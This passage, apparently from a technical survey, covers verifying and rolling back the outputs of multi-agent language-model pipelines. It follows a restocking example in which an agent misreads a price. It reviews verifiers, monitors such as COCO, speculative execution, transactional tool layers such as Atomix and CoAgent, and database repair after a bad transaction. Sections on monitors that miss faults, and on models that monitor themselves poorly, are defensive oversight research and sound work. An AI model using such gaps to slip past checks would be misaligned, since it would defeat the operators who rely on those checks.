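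The company can use different policies for different agents. The Planner could work with the price during the check, since discarding its figure takes almost no time, while the Buyer and the Mailer wait for the result. If the Planner needs 15 of the 60 seconds, this saves 15 seconds on every correct purchase instead of 20, and the company never has to cancel an order because a price failed the check.

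### Choosing what to check

Checking every handover can be slow and expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested five common kinds of verifier and found that a single one can make an output take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Their system, Sherlock, from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, checks only the outputs where a fault would do the most damage and lets later agents start work while the checks run.

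Sherlock represents a pipeline as a graph in which each node is a subtask and each connection carries one node's output to another. To find the vulnerable nodes, Ro and colleagues first run the workflow normally and record the final result y. They then inject a fault at one node n, rerun everything after it and obtain a new result y′. The vulnerability of the node is the average loss of accuracy over many faults:

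vulnerability(n) = E[Δ(y, y′)]

About 53% of the injected faults replace the node's output with a faulty one, 29% change its instructions, and 19% remove some or all of the context from earlier nodes. These proportions follow the failure rates that Cemri and colleagues found in multi-agent runs. Ro and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to 0 so that ordinary variation between runs would not look like an effect of the fault.

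The Sherlock study covered more than 100 workflows and produced over 15,000 execution records. Faults at the last node did the most damage, since no later node could correct them. Faults at the first node were next, because misreading the task there can affect every later step. Nodes that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable, but the number of nodes using an output made little difference. Sherlock therefore checks the last node, then the first, then the others, starting with those that have the most inputs, until it has used its budget for checks.

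This order makes sense when the result is an answer for someone to read. In the restocking pipeline, checking the last node helps only if it happens before the purchase order goes out. The number of nodes that use an output probably also matters more in that pipeline. The Bookkeeper, the Buyer and the Mailer all act on the Planner's figure, so a mistake by the Planner leaves three sets of effects to sort out.

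Sherlock also has to choose a verifier for each node. The five candidates work as follows:

- In Self-Refine, the same model criticises and revises its own answer.
- Advanced-Refine has a larger model write the criticism.
- Self-Consistency samples several answers and takes the majority.
- With LLM-as-a-Judge, one model compares independent answers from others.
- In Debate, models see one another's answers and revise their own before a judge decides.

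A more expensive verifier doesn't always improve accuracy more, and some verifiers make the answers worse. Ro and colleagues therefore score each verifier on each training task by its accuracy gain minus λ times its cost, where λ sets the weight of cost relative to accuracy. They train a small model to predict from the text of a new task which verifier will score highest.

### Working while the check runs

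Speculative execution means starting dependent work before its input has been confirmed. When a node finishes, Sherlock starts its verifier in the background and lets the next nodes run. They can run ahead only until the verifier finishes, the same limit as min(V, D) in the model above. Users can also cap the expected cost of wasted work. Sherlock estimates this as the probability that the verifier will disagree with the output, multiplied by the cost of running and checking the nodes that have gone ahead.

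Ro and colleagues found that, for most verifiers, the revised output matched the original more than 60% of the time on instruction-following, coding and maths tasks. On tool-use tasks, the match rate dropped to between 10% and 13% for some verifiers, so most of the downstream work done before verification finished would be at risk.

A revision doesn't always trigger a rollback, because the new answer may mean the same as the old one. Sherlock compares the two answers using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. It keeps the downstream work if the similarity is above a threshold. Ro and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L separates equivalent answers from different ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.83 on instruction-following tasks and 0.88 on tool use, but 0.56 on code and 0.35 on maths. For code and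 maths, Sherlock therefore redoes all the dependent work whenever the verifier revises an answer.

This caution is necessary in the price example because "The unit price is €1.20" and "The unit price is €12.00" share four of their five words. A word-based comparison might well treat them as matching and keep the Planner's 5,000 units. Sherlock would avoid this mistake if it classed the Reader's task as maths, but reading a price from a supplier's page looks more like tool use.

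If the answers differ too much, Sherlock discards everything that depended on the original, passes on the verifier's corrected version and reruns the affected nodes. If a node fails a check and reruns, Sherlock counts it as complete without a second check.

Ro and colleagues evaluated Sherlock on CoTCollection (instruction-following tasks with several reasoning steps), part of the maths benchmark OMEGA, and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Llama-3.1-8B performed the tasks, and the verifiers used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the same number of checks, Sherlock's placement gave higher accuracy than even or random placement. Sherlock also cut the cost of verification by 26.0% compared with AFlow, which searches for good workflows by trial and error.

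Accuracy rose by 18.3% on average compared with running the workflows without verification. Ro and colleagues don't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The models are small by current standards. Stronger ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, leaving less for the verifiers to correct but also making rollbacks rarer.

Speculative execution reduced the average running time by the following amounts, compared with waiting for each check:

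| Benchmark | Time until all nodes have run | Time until all checks are complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoTCollection | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.9% | 48.7% |

For a purchase, the last column matters more, because the order shouldn't go out while a check is still running. Ro and colleagues' largest reported saving, 48.7%, is the best case in that column. The saving nearly disappeared in the slowest runs on OMEGA, where the 99th percentile of running time fell by only about 5%.

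These results don't show that Sherlock can undo an external effect. Its rollback discards computed answers and computes new ones. Ro and colleagues give web search and file retrieval as example tools, and describe no way to reverse a tool's action. U is therefore close to zero, so acting early can't lose time. If the Buyer had run speculatively, Sherlock could have discarded its record of the order, but the supplier would still have the order. Atomix, a system that treats agents' tool calls as transactions, is meant for such cases.

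COCO, the monitoring system from Liang and colleagues, also restores a faulty agent's saved state and reruns the agent with a diagnosis. It has a similar limit, allowing the agent only one such correction so that the agent and the monitor can't keep contradicting each other.

When COCO restarts from the faulty agent, however, the original workflow keeps running, which Liang and colleagues list as a waste of resources. This would be more serious if the agents could place orders, since one branch might order 5,000 units and the other 500. Their tests covered maths, general knowledge, coding and sentence writing, where an abandoned branch does no harm. On difficult arithmetic problems, monitoring by Llama-3.1-8B added no delay to workflows running on Qwen3-8B, which took 15.0 seconds on average with COCO and 15.6 without it. The workflows took 22.7 seconds when Qwen3-8B monitored itself.

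*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the check to each step of a single agent. In its system, GA-Rollback, a generator takes an action and observes the result, and an assistant then reviews everything so far. If the earliest mistake was in action aₜ, GA-Rollback resets the environment, repeats a₁ to aₜ₋₁, and lets the generator choose a new aₜ with the assistant's feedback.

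That works because all three test environments are simulated: an arithmetic game, a set of household tasks and an online shop. Resetting the shop erases every purchase, but a real supplier would still have the earlier orders, and repeating the actions might place them again.

With Qwen2.5-14B in both roles, GA-Rollback raised the average success rate from 39.2% to 48.8%. In the shop, it used about six times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) and took five times as long as an agent without the assistant. Reflexion, an older method that lets the agent finish, write down what went wrong and try the whole task again, averaged 50.1% while using far fewer resources. Combining the two gave 53.8%. When a task can be restarted without penalty, going back to the exact step that failed seems to add fairly little on its own.

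### When the verifier is wrong

The model above assumed a perfect verifier. A real one sometimes passes a faulty output, which is a missed fault, and sometimes rejects a correct one, which is a false alarm. Let β be the share of faulty outputs that it misses and α the share of correct outputs that it rejects. It then rejects a fraction q of all outputs:

q = p · (1 − β) + (1 − p) · α

Acting early saves time whenever the verifier accepts an output and loses time whenever it rejects one, whether or not the verifier is right. The break-even point therefore applies to q instead of p.

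Verifier errors can reverse the decision. Suppose 2% of prices are wrong and undoing takes 600 seconds. With a perfect verifier, acting early is slightly faster, because 2% is below the break-even point of about 3%. Now suppose the verifier misses 28% of the wrong prices and rejects 10% of the correct ones. It then rejects about 11% of all prices, so checking first is much faster, and nearly nine in ten of the rollbacks from acting early would be unnecessary. Under either policy, the wrong prices that the verifier misses go through, and somebody has to find them later.

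The 28% is the share of faults that GPT-4o missed when it checked the first agent's output in Singh and Pawar's experiment. The 10% is invented. Ro et al., Liang et al. and Li et al. mainly report the accuracy of the final results, which combines the effects of missed faults, false alarms and bad corrections in a single number. Their comparisons still give some idea of what goes wrong.

A verifier that can only accept, reject or select has fewer ways to damage a correct output than one that rewrites it. In one of Ro and colleagues' tests on tool use, a judge model wrote a new answer based on the majority of several sampled answers, and accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 65.8% without a verifier. When the same judge only picked one of the existing answers, accuracy was 71.4%. Ro and colleagues suggest that the judge's training in evaluation had made it worse at following formatting instructions,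 which matter a great deal in a tool call.

False alarms seem to be a particular problem when the verifier steps in too early. In the household tasks, an agent may have to open several cupboards before it finds the right object, and the verifier can mistake this searching for an error. Li and colleagues therefore let the generator take six actions before the first review. The success rate was 88.1% with this delay, 80.6% without it, and 78.3% with no verifier.

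They also discard feedback when the assistant's model gave its own words an average probability below 0.93. Removing this filter lowered success by 1.8 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the task. The filter only removes feedback the model is unsure about, so it can't help when the assistant is confidently wrong or fails to notice a fault.

A model is likely to miss some of its own mistakes because whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. Liang and colleagues tested this by swapping the model that monitors:

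| Model doing the work | Monitor | Average score without COCO | Average score with COCO | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.581 | 0.585 | 0.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.581 | 0.636 | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.699 | 0.742 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.699 | 0.744 | 6.5% |

Llama gained almost nothing from monitoring itself, and its accuracy on the difficult arithmetic problems fell from 56.5% to 52.0%. It gained far more with Qwen as the monitor, but Qwen is also the stronger model, so the improvement may come as much from Qwen's ability as from its independence. The last two rows are more informative about independence because the separate monitor, Llama, is the weaker model. Llama monitored Qwen at least as well as Qwen monitored itself, but the difference was tiny, and Qwen did better on the coding tasks when it monitored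 itself.

The verifier's ability clearly matters. When Li and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-14B as the generator and varied the size of the assistant, success in the arithmetic game rose from 6.8% with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant to 19.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one. All the assistants came from the same model family as the generator, so a verifier can be useful without being very different from the model it checks.

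*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) goes further and lets the agent decide when to go back. The agent can call a rollback tool if, for instance, it keeps repeating actions without progress or now believes one of its assumptions is wrong. It then returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The tool could help an agent that is visibly stuck, but the Reader was not stuck and had no reason to doubt €1.20.

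Adding verifiers doesn't help if they all miss the same faults. If 2% of prices are wrong and one verifier misses 28% of those, about 0.56% of all prices are wrong and get through. A second verifier that also misses 28%, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would reduce this to about 0.16%. One that misses the same faults would leave it at 0.56%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes independent errors, while agents in practice often share models and inputs and so fail together.

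The restocking company would probably do better with an ordinary program that looks up the product in the price list than with a second language model that reads the same supplier page. The lookup takes about a second, so it can run before every purchase, and the page's layout can't cause it to misplace a decimal point. But if the Reader also maintains the price list, the list may contain the same wrong price of €1.20, and the program would then pass the error.

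## How can agents act before the check is finished and still undo their actions?

Sherlock's rollback only discards computed answers, which isn't enough for agents that use tools. Their system has to hold back irreversible effects until the check passes, and undo everything that followed from the rejected output if it fails. Time Warp, a method for parallel simulation, does both, and several recent systems apply similar ideas to agents.

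### Time Warp

In Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985), every message has a timestamp in virtual time, a numbering that fixes the order in which events should appear to happen. Each process has its own clock and must read its messages in timestamp order, but a message with an earlier timestamp may still be in transit, and the process can't detect it. Under Time Warp, the process reads the earliest message it has without waiting, and rolls back if one with an earlier timestamp arrives.

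To be able to undo its actions, each process keeps copies of its past states and of the messages it has read. For every message it sends, it also keeps an antimessage, a copy that is identical except for a minus sign.

A price check fits this scheme if the verifier's correction counts as a message that the Planner should have read before the price. Suppose the Reader sends €1.20 at virtual time 10, to the verifier with timestamp 20 and to the Planner with timestamp 40. If the price is wrong, the verifier sends the Planner a correction with timestamp 30. If the price is right, it sends nothing. The run then goes as follows:

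1. The Planner has the price but no correction, so it sets its clock to 40 and sends "5,000 units" to the Buyer and the Mailer with timestamp 50.
2. The verifier finishes, and its correction to €12.00 reaches the Planner with timestamp 30.
3. The Planner restores the last state it saved before time 30 and sends the antimessages for both copies of "5,000 units".
4. The Planner reads the correction, then the price, and sends "500 units".

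When a message and its antimessage meet in the same queue, they delete each other. If the Mailer has not yet read "5,000 units", both disappear and the Mailer carries on. If the Buyer has already read it, the Buyer goes back to a state from before time 50 and sends antimessages for everything it has sent since. If an antimessage arrives first, it waits in the queue for its message.

Jefferson notes that this can't cause the domino effect, because at worst every process goes back to the virtual time at which the rollback started. He assumes that processes are deterministic, but a language model that gives a different answer the second time should do little harm, because the antimessages have withdrawn everything from the first attempt.

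No antimessage can delete an order that the supplier has already received. To decide when such an effect may leave, Time Warp uses global virtual time (GVT):

GVT = min(all processes' clocks, send times of all unprocessed messages)

No process can roll back to before GVT, and GVT never decreases, so the system can release an effect once GVT has passed its timestamp. It can also delete messages from before GVT and all but one of each process's states from before GVT. In the example, GVT can't go above 10 while the price is unread in the verifier's queue. While the verifier is working, its clock keeps GVT at 20. The Buyer may already have produced its order at time 50, but the order stays inside the system until no correction can arrive. Computing GVT exactly would require reading every clock at the same instant, so the system uses a slightly old estimate, which is safe because GVT never decreases.

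The output commit rule made the Buyer wait until records of earlier events were in stable storage. Time Warp makes it wait until the earlier events themselves are final, and the check can be one of those events. But the check must be part of the event sequence from the start. If the company planned no check and someone notices the wrong price an hour later, the order has already gone out and the saved states no longer exist.

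Jefferson argues that discarded work shouldn't count as a loss, since the process would otherwise have spent that time waiting, but this argument doesn't account for the price of model calls.

### Guessing the next step

In Time Warp, processes can influence one another only through timestamped messages. Ordinary programs also influence one another through files and other shared parts of a computer. Speculator, which Nightingale, Chen and Flinn built into Linux in 2005, tracks these influences.

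When a program has to wait for an answer from a remote file server, Speculator saves the program's state and lets it continue with a guess, the answer it would normally get. If the program then writes a file and another program on the same computer reads it, that program also depends on the guess, so Speculator saves its state too. Speculator holds back anything a user or another computer could see until the server confirms the guess. If the guess was wrong, Speculator returns all the dependent programs to their saved states.

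In the restocking pipeline, this rule would hold back the order and the emails. It would also stop the Planner if its language model runs on another company's servers, because a request to the model is a message to another computer. A practical rule has to let agents send some messages before the check is finished.

In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues do this for messages that cause no lasting effect. While a slow model or tool works out its answer, a fast model predicts it, and the system starts the next call using the prediction. When the real answer arrives, the system works out which call should come next. If it has already started exactly that call, it uses the result. Otherwise it discards the prediction and proceeds as usual.

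When GPT-5 played chess against itself, a faster setting of the same model guessed the opponent's next move. With three guesses per move, one was right 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time. In simulated customer service for a shop, fast models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls.

Ye and colleagues also derive how much time the method can save. If p is the probability that at least one guess leads to the right next call, s is the average duration of the real call and f that of the prediction, the long-run saving is

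p / (1 + p) · s / (s + f)

Even instant, perfect guesses would cut the running time only by half, because the basic method makes no new guess during a step that it has already started early. If guesses are correct with probability 0.547, the limit is a cut of about 35%. Predicting several steps ahead could save more.

The method is lossless, meaning the agents end up doing what they would have done without it, so it doesn't protect against a wrong price. Suppose the fast model guesses last month's price of €12.00, and the Planner starts calculating with it while the Reader is still reading the supplier's page. The Reader then wrongly returns €1.20. Because the guess doesn't match, the system replaces the correct plan of 500 units with the wrong one.

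Ye and colleagues restrict speculation to calls with no visible side effects or with effects that the system can reverse, and they name placing orders as a case where careless speculation is harmful. In one of their experiments, a fast model adjusted a Linux scheduler setting on a live system every second, and a slower model overruled it every 10 to 15 seconds. The computer's 95th-percentile response time averaged 37.93 milliseconds during tuning, compared with 54.00 milliseconds when the slower model worked alone. A bad adjustment was easy to undo because each new value replaced the old one.

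### Atomix

GoEX (Patil and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for letting language-model agents act first and undo afterwards. A person would judge an action by its result, and the system would reverse the action if necessary or at least limit the damage. But an undo function doesn't determine when an effect can safely become permanent.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, first published in February, propose a rule for this. Atomix is a layer of software between agents and their tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources a call touches and what kind of effect it has:

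| Kind of effect | When the tool acts | What the agent receives | If the transaction aborts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Immediately | The tool's real answer | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a write to a local file | At commit | A notice that the write is ready to apply | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | A notice that the call is in a queue | Atomix discards the call |

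Atomix lets a reversible effect reach the outside world immediately, before anyone knows whether it will have to be undone. It holds the other two kinds of effect until the transaction commits.

A transaction in Atomix groups the effects that must succeed or fail together. When it begins, it gets an epoch, a number that gives its place in the order. While the agents work, the adapters record every resource that the transaction reads or affects. Once all its calls have finished, the orchestrator (the program that runs the pipeline) seals the transaction. No reads or effects can be added after that, so a late tool call can't add an effect that was left out of the decision whether to commit.

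A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier ones. Atomix keeps a frontier for each resource, a number showing how far work on that resource is complete. The orchestrator may advance the frontier of resource r to epoch e only when every transaction with an epoch below e that touches r has committed or aborted. A transaction T can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r ∈ R(T)

where R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or affected and e(T) is the latest epoch recorded for those reads and effects.

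A frontier works like GVT for a single resource. If everything depended on a single number, one slow agent would hold up the whole system, but with frontiers, only transactions that share a resource with that agent are delayed. Mohammadi and colleagues found that, on separate tasks, one global lock caused an average wait per task of 564 milliseconds with 16 agents and 2,369 milliseconds with 64, while separate frontiers caused no wait.

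### The Buyer and the Mailer

Suppose the company puts the Bookkeeper's reservation, the Buyer's order and the Mailer's messages into one transaction with epoch 7. The supplier allows free cancellation for a day, so the order counts as reversible. The Buyer places it immediately and receives a real confirmation with a delivery date. The emails are irreversible, so the Mailer's adapter holds them and reports them as queued.

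Another purchase, with epoch 6, is still using the budget table. The orchestrator can't advance the table's frontier to 7 until that purchase finishes, so the restocking transaction waits, even though all its calls are complete.

The price check has to happen before the commit. Atomix doesn't check whether an output is right, but the company can attach its own test to Atomix's pre-commit hook. If the test finds that €1.20 doesn't match the price list, Atomix aborts the transaction. It deletes the queued emails and then runs the compensations in reverse dependency order. The Buyer's order depended on the Bookkeeper's reservation of the money, so Atomix cancels the order before releasing the reservation. If it released the reservation first, another purchase could spend the €6,000 while the company still owed money to the supplier.

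The supplier may already have started packing when the cancellation arrives. If the cancellation fails or results in a fee, Atomix marks the effect as unresolved and reports it to the system's operator.

If the supplier accepted no cancellations, the order would count as irreversible and wait in the queue with the emails. The Buyer would then have no delivery date to pass on. The transaction would also contain several effects that Atomix can't undo. Atomix releases these one at a time, so the order could go through and the emails could still fail after several attempts. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and point out that no layer above the tools can rule it out, because the supplier and the email service have no way to commit together.

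The Reporter also gets some protection. If it reads the budget table in a transaction with epoch 8, it can't commit until epoch 7 has finished. If the table changes in the meantime, Atomix aborts the Reporter's transaction so it can try again with the new figures.

However, Atomix tracks resources but not the agents' contexts, so the Planner's context may still contain €1.20 after the abort. If the orchestrator only reruns the purchase, the Planner will probably choose 5,000 units again, so the Reader or the Planner must also receive the result of the failed test.

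### What the tests of Atomix measured

In their February tests, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing and ran 30 tasks on each of three benchmarks: WebArena (realistic websites), OSWorld (a desktop computer) and τ-bench (conversations with simulated customers). The comparison system, snapshot rollback, restores the workflow to a saved state after a failure and tries again.

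| Benchmark | Success with Atomix | Success with snapshot rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| OSWorld | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| τ-bench | 53.5% | 41.0% |

Only τ-bench shows a sizeable gap between Atomix and snapshot rollback, and that gap of 12.5 percentage points amounts to fewer than four tasks out of 30. It almost disappeared in a later version of the experiment, where Atomix completed 17 of 30 τ-bench tasks cleanly and snapshot rollback completed 16. A run on 114 tasks also found no significant difference. Both did far better than methods that let actions take effect and didn't recover from failures. Those methods succeeded at most 7% of the time in the February tests.

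Most of the recovery seems to come from retries. On a simulated ten-step task, a version of Atomix with retries and compensation but no frontiers succeeded in 93% of runs, and the full system in 90%. Frontiers matter when agents compete, as when four agents tried to cancel or change the same customer order. Locking the order only during each call let through almost five conflicting changes per run, while Atomix let through none in 100 runs.

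Atomix and snapshot rollback differed more clearly in the email tests. In 600 runs where Mohammadi and colleagues expected 1,200 emails, Atomix leaked none, meaning that it sent no email before the email's transaction had committed. Snapshot rollback leaked 1,351. It restored the workflow's memory but didn't remove emails already sent, so its retries sent 151 duplicates. The 1,351 seems to count every email sent without waiting for a commit, including correct ones, so the duplicates are better evidence of harm.

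A later test avoids this ambiguity by using 500 emails that should go out and 500 that shouldn't. Every method sent all the valid emails. Atomix sent none of the invalid ones, whereas snapshot rollback sent 200. Sagas sent 400, because they run compensations after a failure and no compensation can recall an email. Atomix's protection depends on somebody describing each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong effect type, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent.

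These tests provide little evidence about the misread price, because the injected faults were tool failures, such as a call that raised an error, timed out or ran twice. None of them gave an agent a wrong figure that looked right. In the later email test, a rejection by the pre-commit hook was one reason for holding an email back. That shows Atomix can act on a check that fails before the commit, but not how often a real check would catch the misread €1.20.

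The prototype also runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it would reliably avoid repeating or losing effects after a crash if it ran across several machines. Even a complete implementation would treat a commit as final. If someone notices the price an hour after the commit, Atomix will already have sent the emails and accepted the order, and it has no procedure for reopening the transaction.

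### Validating the content before it spreads

Database designers summarise what a transaction should guarantee as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, published in August, redefine all four for agents:

| Property | In a database | For agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomicity | All of a transaction's changes take effect, or none do | Effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed; otherwise the system reverses or compensates what it can |
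| Consistency | A transaction leaves the data in a valid state | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if two runs reach it by different steps |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't interfere with one another | The same applies to agents' contexts, memories and files |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Results, supporting evidence and recovery records survive outside the model's context |

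The new definition of consistency drops log-based recovery's requirement that execution be repeatable. Two runs may use different words and tools as long as both results are acceptable, so the difficulty becomes deciding what counts as acceptable.

Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent called ACID-Agent. In each cycle, it explores the data, writes and runs code, and validates the outcome. If validation succeeds, the agent adds the result to its files and memory. If validation fails, it keeps the failed attempt out of both and can retry the step up to twice.

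ACID-Agent's validation partly relies on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to calculate how probable a piece of text is in a given context. For a choice such as which rows to include, ACID-Agent compares the probability of what the code does with that of the alternatives it considered earlier. For code, it compares the probability with and without the evidence from exploration. A small difference suggests that the evidence gives the step little support, so the agent tries again. Execution errors and criticism from a language model can also trigger a retry.

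ACID-Agent scored 74.6% on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 64.0% with the same model, Qwen3.5-397B. With the stronger GLM-5.2, ACID-Agent's lead was smaller (77.4% against 74.2%), and it cost about five times as much per task.

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation that bears more directly on undoing. They removed the part of the system that kept failed attempts from changing the agent's files and memory, and the score on environmental tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. The test covered only one of the benchmark's six subject areas, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it makes sense that an agent works worse when changes from its failed attempts remain.

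Unlike the Atomix tests, these results concern wrong content, but ACID-Agent might still accept the misread price. If its notes from the supplier's page already contain €1.20, every calculation that uses that price will match them, and the small model would probably flag nothing. The experiments also involve only data files, so they don't test compensation for an order or an email.

### Repairing the work instead of aborting it

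Atomix and ACID-Agent discard a whole transaction or step when something is wrong with it. This can waste several minutes of an agent's work when only one detail has to change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) lets the agent keep its work and repair that detail.

CoAgent is mainly for agents that work on shared data at the same time. Its goal is serialisability, meaning the outcome is the same as if the agents had worked one after another. Databases usually achieve this by locking data until a transaction ends, or by letting transactions run and aborting any whose input data changed before it could commit. With agents, locks can last for minutes, and an abort wastes many model calls.

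CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the lower-ranked agent receives a notification with the new value. It decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. Notifications never go from a lower-ranked agent to a higher-ranked one, so two agents can't keep overturning each other's work.

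In CoAgent, changes to shared data take effect immediately, so they can happen in the wrong order. Every reversible tool that changes something therefore has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool copies its contents. CoAgent can then undo changes that came too early and reapply them in the right order without calling a language model. If a tool has no inverse, as with a payment or an external email, its call has to wait until all higher-placed agents have committed.

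In one experiment, agent A had to repair several online services that were running a faulty version of their software. Agent B had to create a test copy of one of those services. B looked up the version before A had repaired it, and A listed the faulty services before B's copy existed. Without coordination, both reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version. The methods compared as follows:

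| Method | Time | Version in the test copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Aborting and starting again | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

With CoAgent, B received a notification when A repaired the service. B changed only the version in its copy and finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change.

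Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks with ten trials each, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 15% more tokens. Aborting and restarting was slower than running them one after the other and used 83% more tokens. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the results don't measure how often conflicts occur.

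This kind of repair would suit the restocking pipeline. Suppose the Reader stores its price in shared data and corrects it to €12.00 while the others are still working. The Planner receives a notification and changes the quantity from 5,000 units to 500. The Bookkeeper then learns of the new quantity and price, calculates that the total is still €6,000, and keeps its reservation. The Buyer reduces its order, which CoAgent has held back if the supplier doesn't accept cancellations. No correct work is wasted if each agent judges its notification correctly.

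Someone still has to discover that the price is wrong. Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this error, because it assumes that every agent would succeed if it worked alone, and the Reader would have misread the page even when working alone. The correction also has to arrive before the work commits, because on commit CoAgent deletes the copies that its undo functions need.

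## How have computer systems been repaired when a fault was discovered late?

CoAgent can only repair work that hasn't committed. If someone notices the wrong price an hour later, the restocking work has already committed, and other people and agents have kept using the same data. Suppose a colleague has since corrected the supplier's phone number in the shared table, and another agent has reserved €500 for packaging. Restoring an old backup would remove the wrong price, but also the corrected phone number and the packaging reservation.

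Administrators have the same problem after a break-in. The computer treats an intruder's changes like anyone else's, and legitimate users may build on them for weeks before anyone notices. By then, good and bad changes are mixed in the system's current state. An operator's mistake can have the same result. The company also has to remove the effects of one past action without losing the good work that followed, although the Reader isn't malicious.

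### Repairing a database after a bad transaction

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu developed a method for removing malicious transactions that a database has already committed. In *ODAM*, Luenam and Liu implemented it for commercial databases. An intrusion detector supplies a list of bad transactions, and the repair program works out which good ones they affected.

To do this, the program builds a reads-from graph. Transaction Tⱼ reads from Tᵢ if it reads a value that Tᵢ wrote, and the graph then has an arrow from Tᵢ to Tⱼ. A good transaction counts as affected if a path of arrows leads to it from a bad one. The restocking work would look like this:

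| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T₁: Reader | Nothing in the table | Price of €1.20 | Bad |
| T₂: Colleague | Nothing in the table | New phone number | Unaffected |
| T₃: Planner | Price | 5,000 units | Affected |
| T₄: Bookkeeper | Price and quantity | Reservation of €6,000 | Affected |
| T₅: Packaging agent | Packaging budget | Reservation of €500 | Unaffected |
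| T₆: Reporter | Restocking reservation | Report | Affected |

The program undoes T₁, T₃, T₄ and T₆ by restoring the values from before they ran. The phone number and the packaging reservation stay. If an unaffected transaction has since overwritten one of the damaged values without reading it, the new value also stays.

An ordinary database log records what transactions write, so this method also needs a record of what they read. ODAM also repairs the database while it stays in use, which avoids a shutdown, but new transactions can read damaged values before ODAM repairs them.

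The method marks too much. The Bookkeeper's reservation and the Reporter's report are both correct, but the program undoes them because a path leads to them from the wrong price. *Rewriting Histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) presents an algorithm that saves more of the correct work. It rewrites the history to put all the unaffected good transactions first, followed by the bad and affected ones with extra information about their state. Further techniques can then rescue some of the affected good transactions.

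For example, a rescue could work if a bad transaction added €6,000 to a running total and a good one then read the total and added €500. The graph would mark the second transaction as affected, but additions give the same result in either order, so the program could subtract the €6,000 and leave the €500 in place. Subtracting the €6,000 wouldn't be enough if the second transaction had instead refused a purchase because the total was too high.

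### Rewind, repair and replay

Undoing an affected transaction doesn't redo the good work it contained. In the example, somebody would still have to plan the purchase again and write a new report. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, automated this step for an email server. They were mainly thinking of administrators' mistakes, such as a badly configured spam filter that throws away good mail for hours. Their system recovers in three steps:

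1. **Rewind.** It restores the whole server, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator fixes the problem, for instance by changing the filter or installing different mail software.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the users' actions and the incoming deliveries since the snapshot.

Replaying a crash-recovery log would bring back the mistake, so the system intercepts requests before they reach the mail server and records them as verbs. A verb describes what the user wanted rather than what the server did. Brown and Patterson defined 13 verbs for the most common email operations. A verb that deletes a message identifies the message by a permanent name, because the server's message numbers may change after a repair.

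A company with a restocking pipeline would have to choose carefully what to record as a request. If the log contains "order 5,000 units", replay will order 5,000 units again, whereas with "restock this product for up to €6,000" the agents can work out the right quantity from the corrected price.

Replay can also change what people have already seen. For example, a message that a user read yesterday may disappear after the administrator fixes the filter. To detect this, the system keeps a copy or a hash (a short fingerprint) of what it showed each user and compares it with the output during replay. It ignores added messages and changes in message order. If a message the user has seen is now missing or different, the system usually puts a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain the change.

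The user may also have acted on the old message. Someone who deleted it because of what it said might want to keep the new version. The system therefore typically cancels a later deletion that depends on changed content, tells the user, and lets them decide whether to delete the new version.

Rejected mail is harder to handle because the sender may react to the rejection. The system immediately sends a notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying. It delays the final rejection, typically by four hours. If the administrator fixes the server in that time, replay delivers the message. After the final rejection has gone out, replay does not deliver it, because the sender may already have made other arrangements.

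In Brown and Patterson's test with 10,000 simulated users at peak load, the system added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail and 141 to the median session for delivering it. The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day, not counting useless data from a bug. Brown and Patterson left a test with human administrators for a later study, so these results don't measure how often people would recover successfully.

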